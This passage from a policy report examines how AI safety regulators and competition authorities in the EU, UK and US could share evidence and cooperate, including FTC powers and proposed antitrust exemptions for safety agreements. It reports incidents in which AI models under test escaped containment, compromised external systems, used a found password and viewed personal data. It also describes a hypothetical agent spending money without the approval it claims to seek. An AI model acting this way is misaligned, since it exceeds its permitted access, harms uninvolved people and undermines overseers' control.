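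The regulators discuss the AI Act only in connection with manipulation, transparency and people's right to an explanation of decisions about them. They do not mention the AI Office or the duties that the Act places on developers of the most capable models. The omission is understandable because the group was created for the DMA, but it means that the EU's main forum for coordinating digital regulators had not addressed how competition enforcement fits with preventing severe harm from AI.

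The DMA High-Level Group's commitment to further cooperation is uncertain because two versions of its paper are in circulation. In the stamped version, the sub-group proposes more work "in order to establish mechanisms of effective cooperation", including in enforcement. In the unstamped copy published by the Danish competition authority, the aim is only to "explore possible mechanisms". Neither version includes a timetable.

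Coordination with data protection authorities is further ahead. By December 2025 the Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, had published draft joint guidelines on how the Digital Markets Act fits with data protection law. LexBlog reported that they also planned guidelines on the AI Act and data protection, but did not mention any joint guidelines on the AI Act and competition law.

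### Meta v Bundeskartellamt and the duty to consult

EU authorities also have duties to each other that do not depend on the AI Act or the DMA. Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU and its member states to assist each other in carrying out their tasks under the treaties, which is known as the duty of sincere cooperation. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (case C-252/21), decided on 4 July 2023, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this duty requires of a competition authority that needs to apply another regulator's law.

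The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, ruled in 2019 that Facebook was abusing its dominant position. Facebook's terms allowed it to combine users' data from its social network with data from its other services and outside websites. The authority considered this abusive partly because it broke data protection law. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, objected that only data protection authorities could decide whether a company had broken that law.

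The Court held that a competition authority may examine whether a company has broken data protection law if it needs to do so to establish an abuse of dominance. But it has to follow these steps:

1. The competition authority checks whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot depart from that ruling, but remains free to draw its own conclusions under competition law.
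2. If it doubts how far an earlier ruling applies, or a data protection authority is already investigating, the competition authority must consult that authority and seek its cooperation. It must also do so if nobody is investigating but it suspects a breach. Sometimes it may have to wait for the other authority's decision.
3. The data protection authority must respond within a reasonable time, providing any information that could help or raising objections.
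4. If the data protection authority does not object, or does not reply within a reasonable time, the competition authority can continue.

The Bundeskartellamt had contacted the German and Irish data protection authorities, which said they were not investigating similar facts and raised no objection. In the Court's view, the Bundeskartellamt appeared to have met its duty.

Lawyers already connect the judgment with AI. *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market* (Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, 2025) lists it as case law related to Article 74 of the AI Act, and the DMA high-level group cites it as a reason for closer cooperation in individual cases. The steps would suit a case in which an AI company refused to share data with a rival and told the Bundeskartellamt that the AI Act's security rules required it to refuse. The Bundeskartellamt would have to interpret the AI Act,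 so it should ask the responsible AI authority, which would have to answer within a reasonable time. The judgment is less helpful if the AI Act and competition law actually conflict.

However, the duty to consult arises when an authority needs to interpret a law that another authority enforces. The AI Office does not need to interpret competition law to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, so the judgment would not clearly oblige it to tell DG COMP about a suspicious contract it happened to see. The judgment also concerned separate authorities. The AI Office and DG COMP belong to the same institution, so the judgment is a better guide to how the Bundeskartellamt should deal with the AI Office than to how the AI Office should deal with DG COMP.

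### Limits on sharing and reusing evidence

Even when an official wants to share a company's information, confidentiality rules restrict who may see it, and purpose rules restrict what an authority may use it for.

The Act's confidentiality rule, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, requires the Commission, market surveillance authorities and others who apply the Act to protect business secrets, including source code. Lawmakers present confidentiality in the European Commission's *Recital 167*, an introductory passage of the Act, as a way to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. The rule might not prevent the AI Office from showing a document to DG COMP, because both belong to the Commission, whose staff have a general duty of professional secrecy.

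The purpose rule is harder to overcome. Under Article 75a(8), which lawmakers added in 2026, information that the AI Office collects with its new investigative powers "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". If the reporting duty in Article 74(2) applies to the AI Office, the AI Act itself requires the Office to send information to competition authorities, so the Office must be allowed to do it. But punishing an abuse of dominance is not a purpose of the AI Act, so DG COMP would have difficulty using the information as evidence.

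Lawmakers took a strict view of a similar problem in the 2026 regulation. They state in another recital that the authorities may use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the DSA, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. Within the Commission, DG CONNECT enforces both laws. If one department cannot freely use evidence gathered under one law to enforce the other, a looser rule for DG COMP would be hard to defend.

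Purpose limits can also harm safety. Under Regulation 1/2003, the main EU regulation on antitrust procedure, DG COMP may generally use information from its investigations only for the purpose for which it was acquired. If investigators searching an AI developer's offices found a memo showing that managers had hidden a dangerous capability from the AI Office, DG COMP could not simply hand over the memo for use in an AI Act case.

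An authority can sometimes use information as a lead even when it cannot use it as evidence. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use as evidence certain information that companies had given the Commission for another purpose, but could take it into account when deciding whether to open their own investigation. If the Court applied the same reasoning to the AI Act, DG COMP could respond to a tip from the AI Office by using its own powers to obtain the same documents.

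Companies will be more open with safety evaluators if they expect these purpose limits to keep their answers out of competition cases. The limits also stop an authority from using a safety inspection as a pretext to search for something else. If the law required the AI Office to pass everything to DG COMP, DG COMP might get more evidence at first, but developers would soon reveal less to the AI Office.

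### Following a supply deal from the AI Office to DG COMP

Suppose the AI Office is evaluating a frontier model and learns that the developer has agreed to buy all its computing power from one cloud company. In return, the cloud company has promised not to supply the developer's closest rival.

DG COMP would want to know about the deal. *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024), which takes the point of view of DG COMP officials, argues that such a partnership with a large technology company can help a small developer enter the market by securing the computing power it needs. But partnerships can concentrate essential resources in a few hands, make developers dependent on their suppliers and shut out competitors. A promise not to supply a rival would be an obvious concern.

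The AI Office might never see the promise of exclusivity. Evaluators may ask how much computing power the developer used, but they have less reason to ask about the terms of the purchase. They might come across the contract while checking who could gain access to the model in the cloud company's data centres, but someone would then have to recognise the exclusivity clause's importance. The European Commission says the AI Office's staff includes lawyers and economists, but an engineer reading the contract for security risks could easily pass over the clause.

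If the evaluators did notice the clause, they would have no clear duty to report it, because they found it while testing a model. If they had found it while investigating the developer's chatbot, Article 74(2) might apply. The duty would be clearest if a national market surveillance authority had found the clause while inspecting another company's product, because the authority would have to include it in its annual report to the Commission and the relevant national competition authorities.

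The AI Office could still tell DG COMP voluntarily. Under the January 2024 decision, it is expected to work with other departments, and the purpose clause in Article 75a(8) covers information collected with the powers over AI systems, not information from model evaluations. But the general confidentiality rule applies, and a cautious lawyer might worry that the developer would challenge any use of the contract outside the AI Act. Without a procedure or deadline, the AI Office might well do nothing.

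If the tip did reach DG COMP, DG COMP would probably have to treat the contract as a lead. It could demand copies from the developer and the cloud company, or inspect their offices, and use what it obtained as evidence. The companies might argue in court that DG COMP had based its investigation on information it should not have used. DG COMP would also have to decide that the case justified using its limited staff, and no rule obliges it to open an investigation because another department is concerned.

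DG COMP can sometimes find these deals without help. As Kowalski and colleagues point out, companies often announce their partnerships, as Microsoft and OpenAI did in 2019, and by September 2024 DG COMP had sent formal questions to companies about several of them. The AI Office could help most when a public partnership contains a secret clause, because DG COMP would know about the partnership but might see no reason to investigate it.

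## The case for giving one authority both jobs

If one authority did the work of both the AI Office and DG COMP, an evaluator who found a suspicious cloud contract could show it to a competition lawyer in the same organisation. They would not have to settle whose responsibility it was or whether anyone had a duty to report it. Supporters of a combined authority also think it can weigh safety against competition in a single decision, whereas two bodies might give a company conflicting orders.

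Merging the two authorities helps with evidence only if the law lets staff use the same documents for both jobs. The AI Office and DG COMP already belong to one institution, but rules that restrict evidence to the purpose it was collected for still prevent them from sharing much of it.

As of December 2026, no authority in the UK, the EU or the US had full powers over both competition and severe AI risks, though the FTC came closest.

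### How the FTC's powers reach AI safety

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair methods of competition, which include most of what the antitrust laws forbid. It also bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", whether or not they affect competition. The second ban doesn't mention AI, but it can apply to an AI company.

The first is deception. *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, a briefing from the law firm Spencer Fane, defines a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and the misleading claim or omission is important enough to affect the consumer's choices. Suppose a developer advertises that its AI agent always asks before spending money, but its own test records show that the agent often doesn't. The FTC could bring a case over the false claim alone, without proving that the agent was dangerous.

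The second is unfairness, which doesn't require a false claim. The FTC must show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress has therefore told the FTC to consider competition when it judges some kinds of harm. This is close to what supporters of a combined authority want, but it can also work against safety, because a developer could defend a risky release by arguing that the new model gave customers an alternative to the market leader.

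If the FTC wins or settles a case, the resulting order usually lasts 20 years and can require a security programme with regular outside assessments. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. A similar order could require an AI developer to carry out safety testing.

However, Section 5 does not let the FTC require approval before a model's release. It also fits the most serious risks poorly. A model still in testing has no customers to deceive, and it is unclear whether a small chance of catastrophe would count as "likely" injury.

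### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential safety risks. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

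On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence similar to subpoenas. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to reporters (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). These documents would let the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

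Anthropic itself described some incidents when it filed to go public later that month. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that four Anthropic models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests because an error had left the test environment connected to the internet. An early version of one model found a stored password, took control of another organisation's system and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic told everyone affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

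The FTC would find it hard to treat an incident like this as deception unless Anthropic had made misleading claims about its testing. An unfairness claim looks more promising, because the person whose data the model viewed may have had no dealings with Anthropic and no way to avoid the harm. But the FTC would still have to show substantial injury, and the viewing of one person's data might not be enough.

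On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. A spokesperson told Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name the companies.

OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Anthropic warned investors that the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs models. It also warned that its stance on AI safety could provoke "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

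The inquiry is good evidence for part of the case for a combined authority. Unlike CAISSI, the FTC can compel companies to produce records of their failures. It also knows these companies from its competition work. In January 2025 it published a staff report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic, based partly on documents it had compelled. If the new documents revealed an exclusive cloud deal, the FTC's antitrust lawyers would already know the background, and the law lets FTC staff use such documents for the agency's official work.

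But the reported scope of the inquiry is consumer protection, and nothing made public by early December showed the FTC weighing safety against competition. The FTC has also had disputes over its remit, because it shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. In 2024 the two agencies had to negotiate who would investigate which AI companies. The FTC took Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Justice Department took Nvidia.

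### The FTC chair's change of approach

In January 2025, days before he became FTC chair, Andrew Ferguson argued that the agency "must not charge headlong to regulate AI" but must stop large technology companies from controlling AI developers to protect their own dominance. He made the argument in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), published with that month's staff report.

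That May, Ferguson told a congressional committee, "We see how things go and then we address problems as they arise," and warned against intervening too early in a technology that was changing faster than its engineers could predict, according to The Record's *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that as late as August 2026, when the safety inquiry was already under way, he said the FTC's consumer enforcement in AI focused on companies whose products did not live up to their marketing.

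Ferguson could say that the inquiry fits his earlier position, since serious incidents had happened by the time the FTC demanded documents. But Curi reports that he also agrees that companies should not release unsafe AI systems, which goes further than that position. Putting this view into practice would require someone to judge a system's safety before its release, and Section 5 provides no procedure for that.

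Since October, Ferguson has also helped lead the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force. According to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), the force has told AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix them, but it has no statutory authority. The US has therefore joined competition enforcement and AI safety through one official more than through one institution.

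### Authorities with both remits in Ireland and France

Ireland has a clearer institutional example, though on a much smaller scale. The Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC) enforces competition law, reviews mergers and checks the safety of many consumer products. In 2025 the Irish government also made it a market surveillance authority under the AI Act, alongside regulators of finance, data protection, medicines and other fields.

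The CCPC's work under the AI Act builds on its product safety role. If a toy contained a high-risk AI system, the CCPC could demand the technical documentation, test the toy and order it off the market. In a competition case, it can search business premises, refer serious cartel cases to the public prosecutor and seek fines of up to 10% of turnover, which a court must confirm.

Under Article 74(2), CCPC product inspectors must report annually to the national competition authority on anything they find of potential interest to competition enforcement. That authority is the CCPC itself, so the inspectors can tell their colleagues as soon as they find something. But there will be few inspections to learn from until the postponed rules for AI in regulated products apply in August 2028.

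France is a weaker example of a combined authority than it appears. The DGCCRF, the economy ministry's directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control, investigates anticompetitive conduct, but the independent Autorité de la concurrence decides the important cases. The DGCCRF can settle only local cases involving companies with French turnover of up to €50 million each and €200 million together. A case against a leading AI developer would be far above those limits.

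In September 2025 the French government proposed making the DGCCRF the country's main contact point for the AI Act. Under the plan, which needed parliament's approval, the directorate would work with Arcom, the media regulator, to enforce the bans on AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. They would also check that companies tell people when they are dealing with AI. This work would suit the DGCCRF, which has long investigated misleading sales methods.

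Other governments kept the jobs separate. Germany's draft law, for instance, named the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, as the main AI supervisor. General competition enforcement stayed with the Bundeskartellamt.

Neither the CCPC nor the DGCCRF supervises the most capable models, because the EU reserves that job for the AI Office. Their experience can show whether product inspectors and competition investigators work better in the same authority, but not whether the same would be true of staff who test whether models can help with biological weapons.

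### Shared competition powers in the UK

The UK gives some regulators both jobs without merging them with the CMA. Ofcom, the FCA and the regulators of energy, water, rail and aviation can each enforce the bans on anticompetitive agreements and abuse of dominance in their own sectors. They cannot block mergers or prosecute cartels.

When both the CMA and a sector regulator have the power to take a case, they decide which is better placed to do so, based on factors such as knowledge of the sector and experience of similar cases. Only one of them can pursue the case at a time. If they disagree about which should take it, the CMA decides. The CMA can also take over a regulator's case at an early stage if it thinks this would better promote competition.

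Ofcom's case against Royal Mail shows what a regulator with both jobs can do. In 2014 Royal Mail announced price changes that penalised Whistl, which had begun competing with it to deliver letters. Royal Mail had warned that such competition threatened the universal postal service, which delivers to every address at a uniform price. Ofcom has a legal duty to protect that service, so it understood the public service argument as well as the competition law. It found that Royal Mail had abused its dominant position and in 2018 fined it £50 million. An AI regulator might have to assess a company's safety claims in the same way, but it would need to take less than four years.

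The wider record of shared powers is less encouraging. Sector regulators used their competition powers so rarely that in 2013 Parliament strengthened their duty to consider competition law before using their own sector rules. The FCA received its competition powers in April 2015, and in February 2019 it issued its first decision that a company had broken competition law.

An AI regulator could join this system if Parliament created one and defined which companies it covered. Those companies would be harder to define than water or rail companies, because banks, broadcasters and hospitals all use AI. A regulator covering every organisation that uses AI would overlap with most of the other regulators. It would be more practical to cover a narrower group, such as developers whose models exceed a computing threshold.

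The AI Security Institute in its present form would be a poor choice for the job. It specialises in testing models, not analysing markets, and the companies that now give it access voluntarily would probably be more guarded if it could fine them 10% of their turnover. Parliament could avoid this problem by keeping the Institute as a separate testing body that advises the new regulator.

### Objections and replies

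When two authorities disagree, they usually have to write to each other, and outsiders may learn of the dispute. In a combined authority, the head can settle the matter in a meeting and may sacrifice one goal without outsiders knowing there was a conflict. British sector regulators also had competition powers but used them infrequently, which suggests that this danger is real.

Ferguson's public comments show how difficult it could be to tell which goal was taking priority. Walker reports that Ferguson accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. A company can exaggerate distant dangers while neglecting present ones, so Ferguson can hold this view and investigate the same companies over safety without contradiction. But an official who suspects that safety warnings are a way to exclude rivals may dismiss a warning that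 is true.

Supporters can reply that the law could require a combined authority to publish its reasons and say how it weighed each goal. Having several commissioners decide also helps, since outvoted commissioners can publish their objections, as Ferguson did in a partial dissent in January 2025. This safeguard depends on having commissioners who disagree, and President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025.

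A combined authority might also lack technical expertise. The FTC employs mainly lawyers and economists, and although it has technologists, it has no programme for testing frontier models comparable to those of CAISI or the AI Security Institute. A combined authority could hire such people or borrow them, and the FTC has said it will seek information from outside AI organisations. But if an evaluator such as METR has to hand over what developers have shown it, developers may show it less next time.

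The last objection is that one change of leadership can alter both policies at once. In 2024, under chair Lina Khan, the FTC took action against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, and in December 2025, when he was chair, the FTC cancelled the resulting order. It had concluded that the order unduly burdened AI innovation and was inconsistent with the Trump administration's AI policy, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*.

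The FTC then proposed a new use for the same law. A presidential order had told it to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". Under the resulting draft policy, described in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the FTC would pursue companies that steer their models towards undisclosed aims, including ideological ones, instead of the aims users request or reasonably expect. The draft was part of a wider effort to reduce AI regulation, yet Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* calls its reading of the deception power "fairly aggressive". Under that reading, a future chair might even argue that a safety measure was deceptive, for example if a developer secretly trained a model to give weaker answers to questions about dangerous viruses.

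Separate authorities would not necessarily prevent such swings, because a president who can replace the head of one agency can often replace the head of another. Even the regulator proposed in the three bills before Congress would belong to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss. Clear duties set by statute would give more protection, because a new chair can cancel an order or withdraw a policy statement, but only Congress can change a statute.

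## The case for a legal shield when AI companies cooperate on safety

If rival AI companies agreed to delay a dangerous model, even an authority responsible for both AI safety and competition would have to judge the agreement under existing competition law. Supporters of a legal shield want to change that law, or at least have officials say in advance how they will apply it. They argue that competition pushes AI companies to cut corners on safety, and that fear of antitrust law stops them from solving the problem together.

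All the developers might prefer longer testing for everyone, but none wants to wait alone and lose its lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly, although both would do better by cooperating. Appeals to conscience have achieved little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused (Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026).

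A binding agreement would be more reliable, but the penalties for breaking antitrust law are severe. Private claimants can recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even when federal officials choose not to. A company's lawyers may therefore veto an agreement that would probably survive in court. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this legal risk could deter companies from testing jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, even where the benefits are clear.

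Supporters disagree about how much protection companies need. Some want an antitrust exemption, a statutory rule that stops antitrust law from applying to defined conduct. Others would settle for a safe harbour, in which an authority publishes the conditions under which it considers conduct lawful or will not challenge it.

### How US law would judge three safety agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a company that pauses alone does not break it. Courts condemn some agreements outright, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, and lawyers call these illegal *per se*. Once a claimant proves that such an agreement existed, the companies cannot defend it by showing that it did good.

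Courts judge most other agreements case by case, under the "rule of reason". The claimant first has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a better product. The claimant can reply that the companies could have achieved that benefit in a less restrictive way. If this doesn't settle the dispute, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

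Sharing information about attacks is the easiest kind of cooperation to defend. Suppose OpenAI notices thousands of accounts querying its model to copy its abilities through distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI could send Anthropic the accounts' network addresses, their patterns of behaviour and coded fingerprints of their prompts, so that Anthropic could look for the same attackers. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that exchanging information with competitors is not automatically illegal. Details about attackers reveal little about prices or plans, and they help both companies protect their products.

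The antitrust risk rises if the companies also exchange customer lists or launch dates. It rises further if they agree on which customers to cut off, because a court could see that as a group boycott.

Courts would probably also judge joint testing of unreleased models under the rule of reason. Two developers that find each other's mistakes can both sell safer products, a benefit that courts recognise. But each would learn what the other's next model can do and roughly when it will go on sale, and might adjust its own plans. The companies could reduce this risk by using a separate testing team, or an outside evaluator who passes on only the safety findings. They would greatly increase the risk if they agreed that neither would release a model until the other was satisfied.

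A joint pause in training is the hardest form of safety cooperation to defend, because it looks like an agreement to limit output. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which explained that courts condemn such agreements automatically because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". The Court made an exception in that case and applied the rule of reason, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things. AI developers would struggle to claim the same exception, since they can sell their models without agreeing on anything.

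Much depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead describes a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once they meet set safety thresholds.

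If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but if they all sign a contract to pause, a court may automatically find it illegal. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another's work, and courts sometimes infer an agreement between rivals from their matching contracts with a common partner. A pause needs firm commitments, checks and penalties to work, but these are also the best evidence of an agreement between the rivals.

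Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be able to use safety as a defence. The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding, so clients had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In the Court's view, Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and courts applying the rule of reason should consider only how an agreement affects competition.

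AI developers who defended a pause by saying that the race between them was dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers. They would do better to present safety as a benefit to competition, for example by showing that shared tests help customers compare products. That argument could work for joint testing, but it would be much less convincing for a pause, which is meant to stop the companies competing for a while.

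Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by test results, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from an AI company. However, an antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that *Professional Engineers* may prevent courts and agencies from weighing benefits unrelated to competition against competitive harm, and that the agencies lack the expertise to do so.

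Coordination between authorities can only partly protect companies from lawsuits over safety cooperation. If CAISI, the US safety body, told the Justice Department that a pause would prevent a disaster, the department could choose not to sue. But if customers sued, the judge might have to treat the same advice as irrelevant.

### The position in the EU and the UK

Agreements that slow technical progress can also break EU law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission told the companies that other parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including discussions of quality standards. Joint safety tests for AI might be acceptable too, whereas a joint pause would look more like the agreement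 that the Commission punished.

Unlike a US court applying the *per se* rule, the Commission must consider whether even a serious restriction meets the four conditions for an exception. AI companies could argue that a pause improves their products and passes the benefit to consumers. They would find it harder to show that enough competition remained if all the leading developers had stopped.

UK law has a similar prohibition and similar conditions, but the Competition Act 1998 also lets ministers exclude agreements from the prohibition for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy. They used this power in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate supplies during the pandemic. In its guidance on environmental agreements, the CMA also promises not to fine companies that discuss a plan with it in advance and follow its advice. It could make a similar offer for AI safety without new legislation.

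American AI companies sell their models in Europe, so a US exemption would not fully protect them. Developers planning a worldwide pause would need to satisfy the Commission and the CMA as well.

### The requests for protection

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They said the guidelines no longer reflected current law. The FTC voted 3–2, with Ferguson against.

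The guidelines did not mention AI, but under them the agencies would not normally have challenged a research collaboration if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. This protection might have covered two AI developers working together on safety research. It would not have covered a joint pause, because it excluded agreements that were automatically illegal.

In February 2026 the two agencies asked for public comments on possible new guidelines. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists the RAND research institute and the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, among those that asked the agencies to cover AI safety. The Trump administration showed some sympathy for part of this request in April, when it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. Senators introduced an exemption bill in July, but the agencies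 still had not issued guidance on AI security when Just Security published its article afterward.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that each leading AI company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He did not propose to halt training. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. That support could be an antitrust exemption, official guidance, or a law that set the limits directly.

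Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, and that officials resisted the request.

On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary AI safety accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. A company can adopt all of these without making any agreement with its rivals, and the reported terms include no protection from antitrust law.

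The accord could not have provided much protection in any case. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that informal approval from officials did not excuse oil companies for acting together to raise prices. Courts sometimes infer immunity from a detailed system of regulation, but a voluntary accord is not one.

By November, Amodei was concentrating on legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a law with "speed limits" to stop AI from fully automating its own improvement. Such a law could make an exemption less important, since companies that obey a legal limit are not making an agreement with their rivals.

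### The Schiff-Banks bill

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would create two exemptions from U.S. antitrust law, one for sharing information and assistance and another for coordinated delays. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 July 2026, and it has one sponsor from each party in the House of Representatives.

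Both exemptions apply only to a list of security risks. The list covers serious disruption of critical infrastructure, models that help people build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, and AI that becomes much harder to oversee or shut down. It also covers AI that improves itself in a way that makes one of the other risks likely, and theft or distillation of models by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that significantly threatens national security. Finally, it includes vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates a listed risk or benefits one of those countries. Companies could not use the exemptions to cooperate on job losses or biased decisions.

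The first exemption would let companies exchange information or assistance to identify, test for or reduce a listed risk. Assistance includes data, software, hardware and staff, so two developers could lend each other engineers to test an unreleased model. Companies would not have to tell the government. A company receiving assistance would have to use it for security and keep reasonable internal controls to limit other uses.

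The second exemption would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI. In Just Security's example, several developers want to give the government more than the 30 days it has to review a model under a voluntary scheme, but each might agree to this only if the others did too. Before starting, the companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They would not need permission or have to wait for a reply.

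Companies could use either exemption only if they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk. Under the bill, a purpose is exclusive if no more than an insubstantial part of the action has another purpose. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove on the balance of probabilities that they met this test. The exemption would therefore help them win a lawsuit but would not necessarily spare them the cost of defending it.

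The purpose test could exclude companies acting in good faith. Amodei wants a slower pace partly to give the public more time to debate how society should use AI. That aim is respectable but isn't on the bill's list, so a company that gave it as an important reason for a pause could lose its protection.

The bill bars companies from using the information-sharing exemption to fix prices, divide markets, monopolise, organise boycotts or exchange price or cost information. These exclusions do not apply to coordinated delays, perhaps because a delay can itself resemble a boycott or a division of the market. That leaves the purpose test as the main protection against abuse of delays. Just Security considers abuse "highly unlikely" under the bill's safeguards, which seems too confident for delays. A company with a dangerous model and a shrinking lead would have both safety and commercial reasons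 to want a delay, and a judge would have to decide how much the commercial reasons mattered.

The Justice Department could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if it showed that the agreement was likely to increase the listed risks overall, for example because a pause would let a less careful developer take the lead. Antitrust lawyers are not well qualified to judge that. CAISSI would be the obvious adviser, but the bill gives neither it nor the FTC a role.

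The bill also requires the Justice Department to keep the notices from the public and use them only to decide whether to seek a court order. The department could perhaps show CAISSI a notice to get advice on such a case, but it could not pass one on just because the danger described might interest safety officials. Companies might therefore tell the Justice Department about a serious risk without the government's own safety body learning of it.

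The bill's progress is hard to follow. On 15 September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said lawmakers had put it into the annual defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year, although the headline describes only an attempt. Congress had not completed the defence bill by early December, so the exemption was not yet law, and it was unclear whether the final text would include it.

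### Existing protections

The Schiff-Banks bill borrows heavily from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies can also consider an older law on joint research, and can ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement.

| Protection | What it covers | Effect on private lawsuits | Main weakness for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
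| National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 | Joint research, testing and production | Guarantees the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses | Does not cover limits on members' separate research |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Exchanging information and help on cyber threats | Exempts the conduct | Does not cover most dangers from AI models themselves |
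| Business review letter | Whatever plan the companies describe | None | Gives only the Justice Department's current intentions |
| Schiff-Banks bill | Information, assistance and delays for listed risks | Exempts the conduct if companies prove their purpose | Not law as of early December 2026 |

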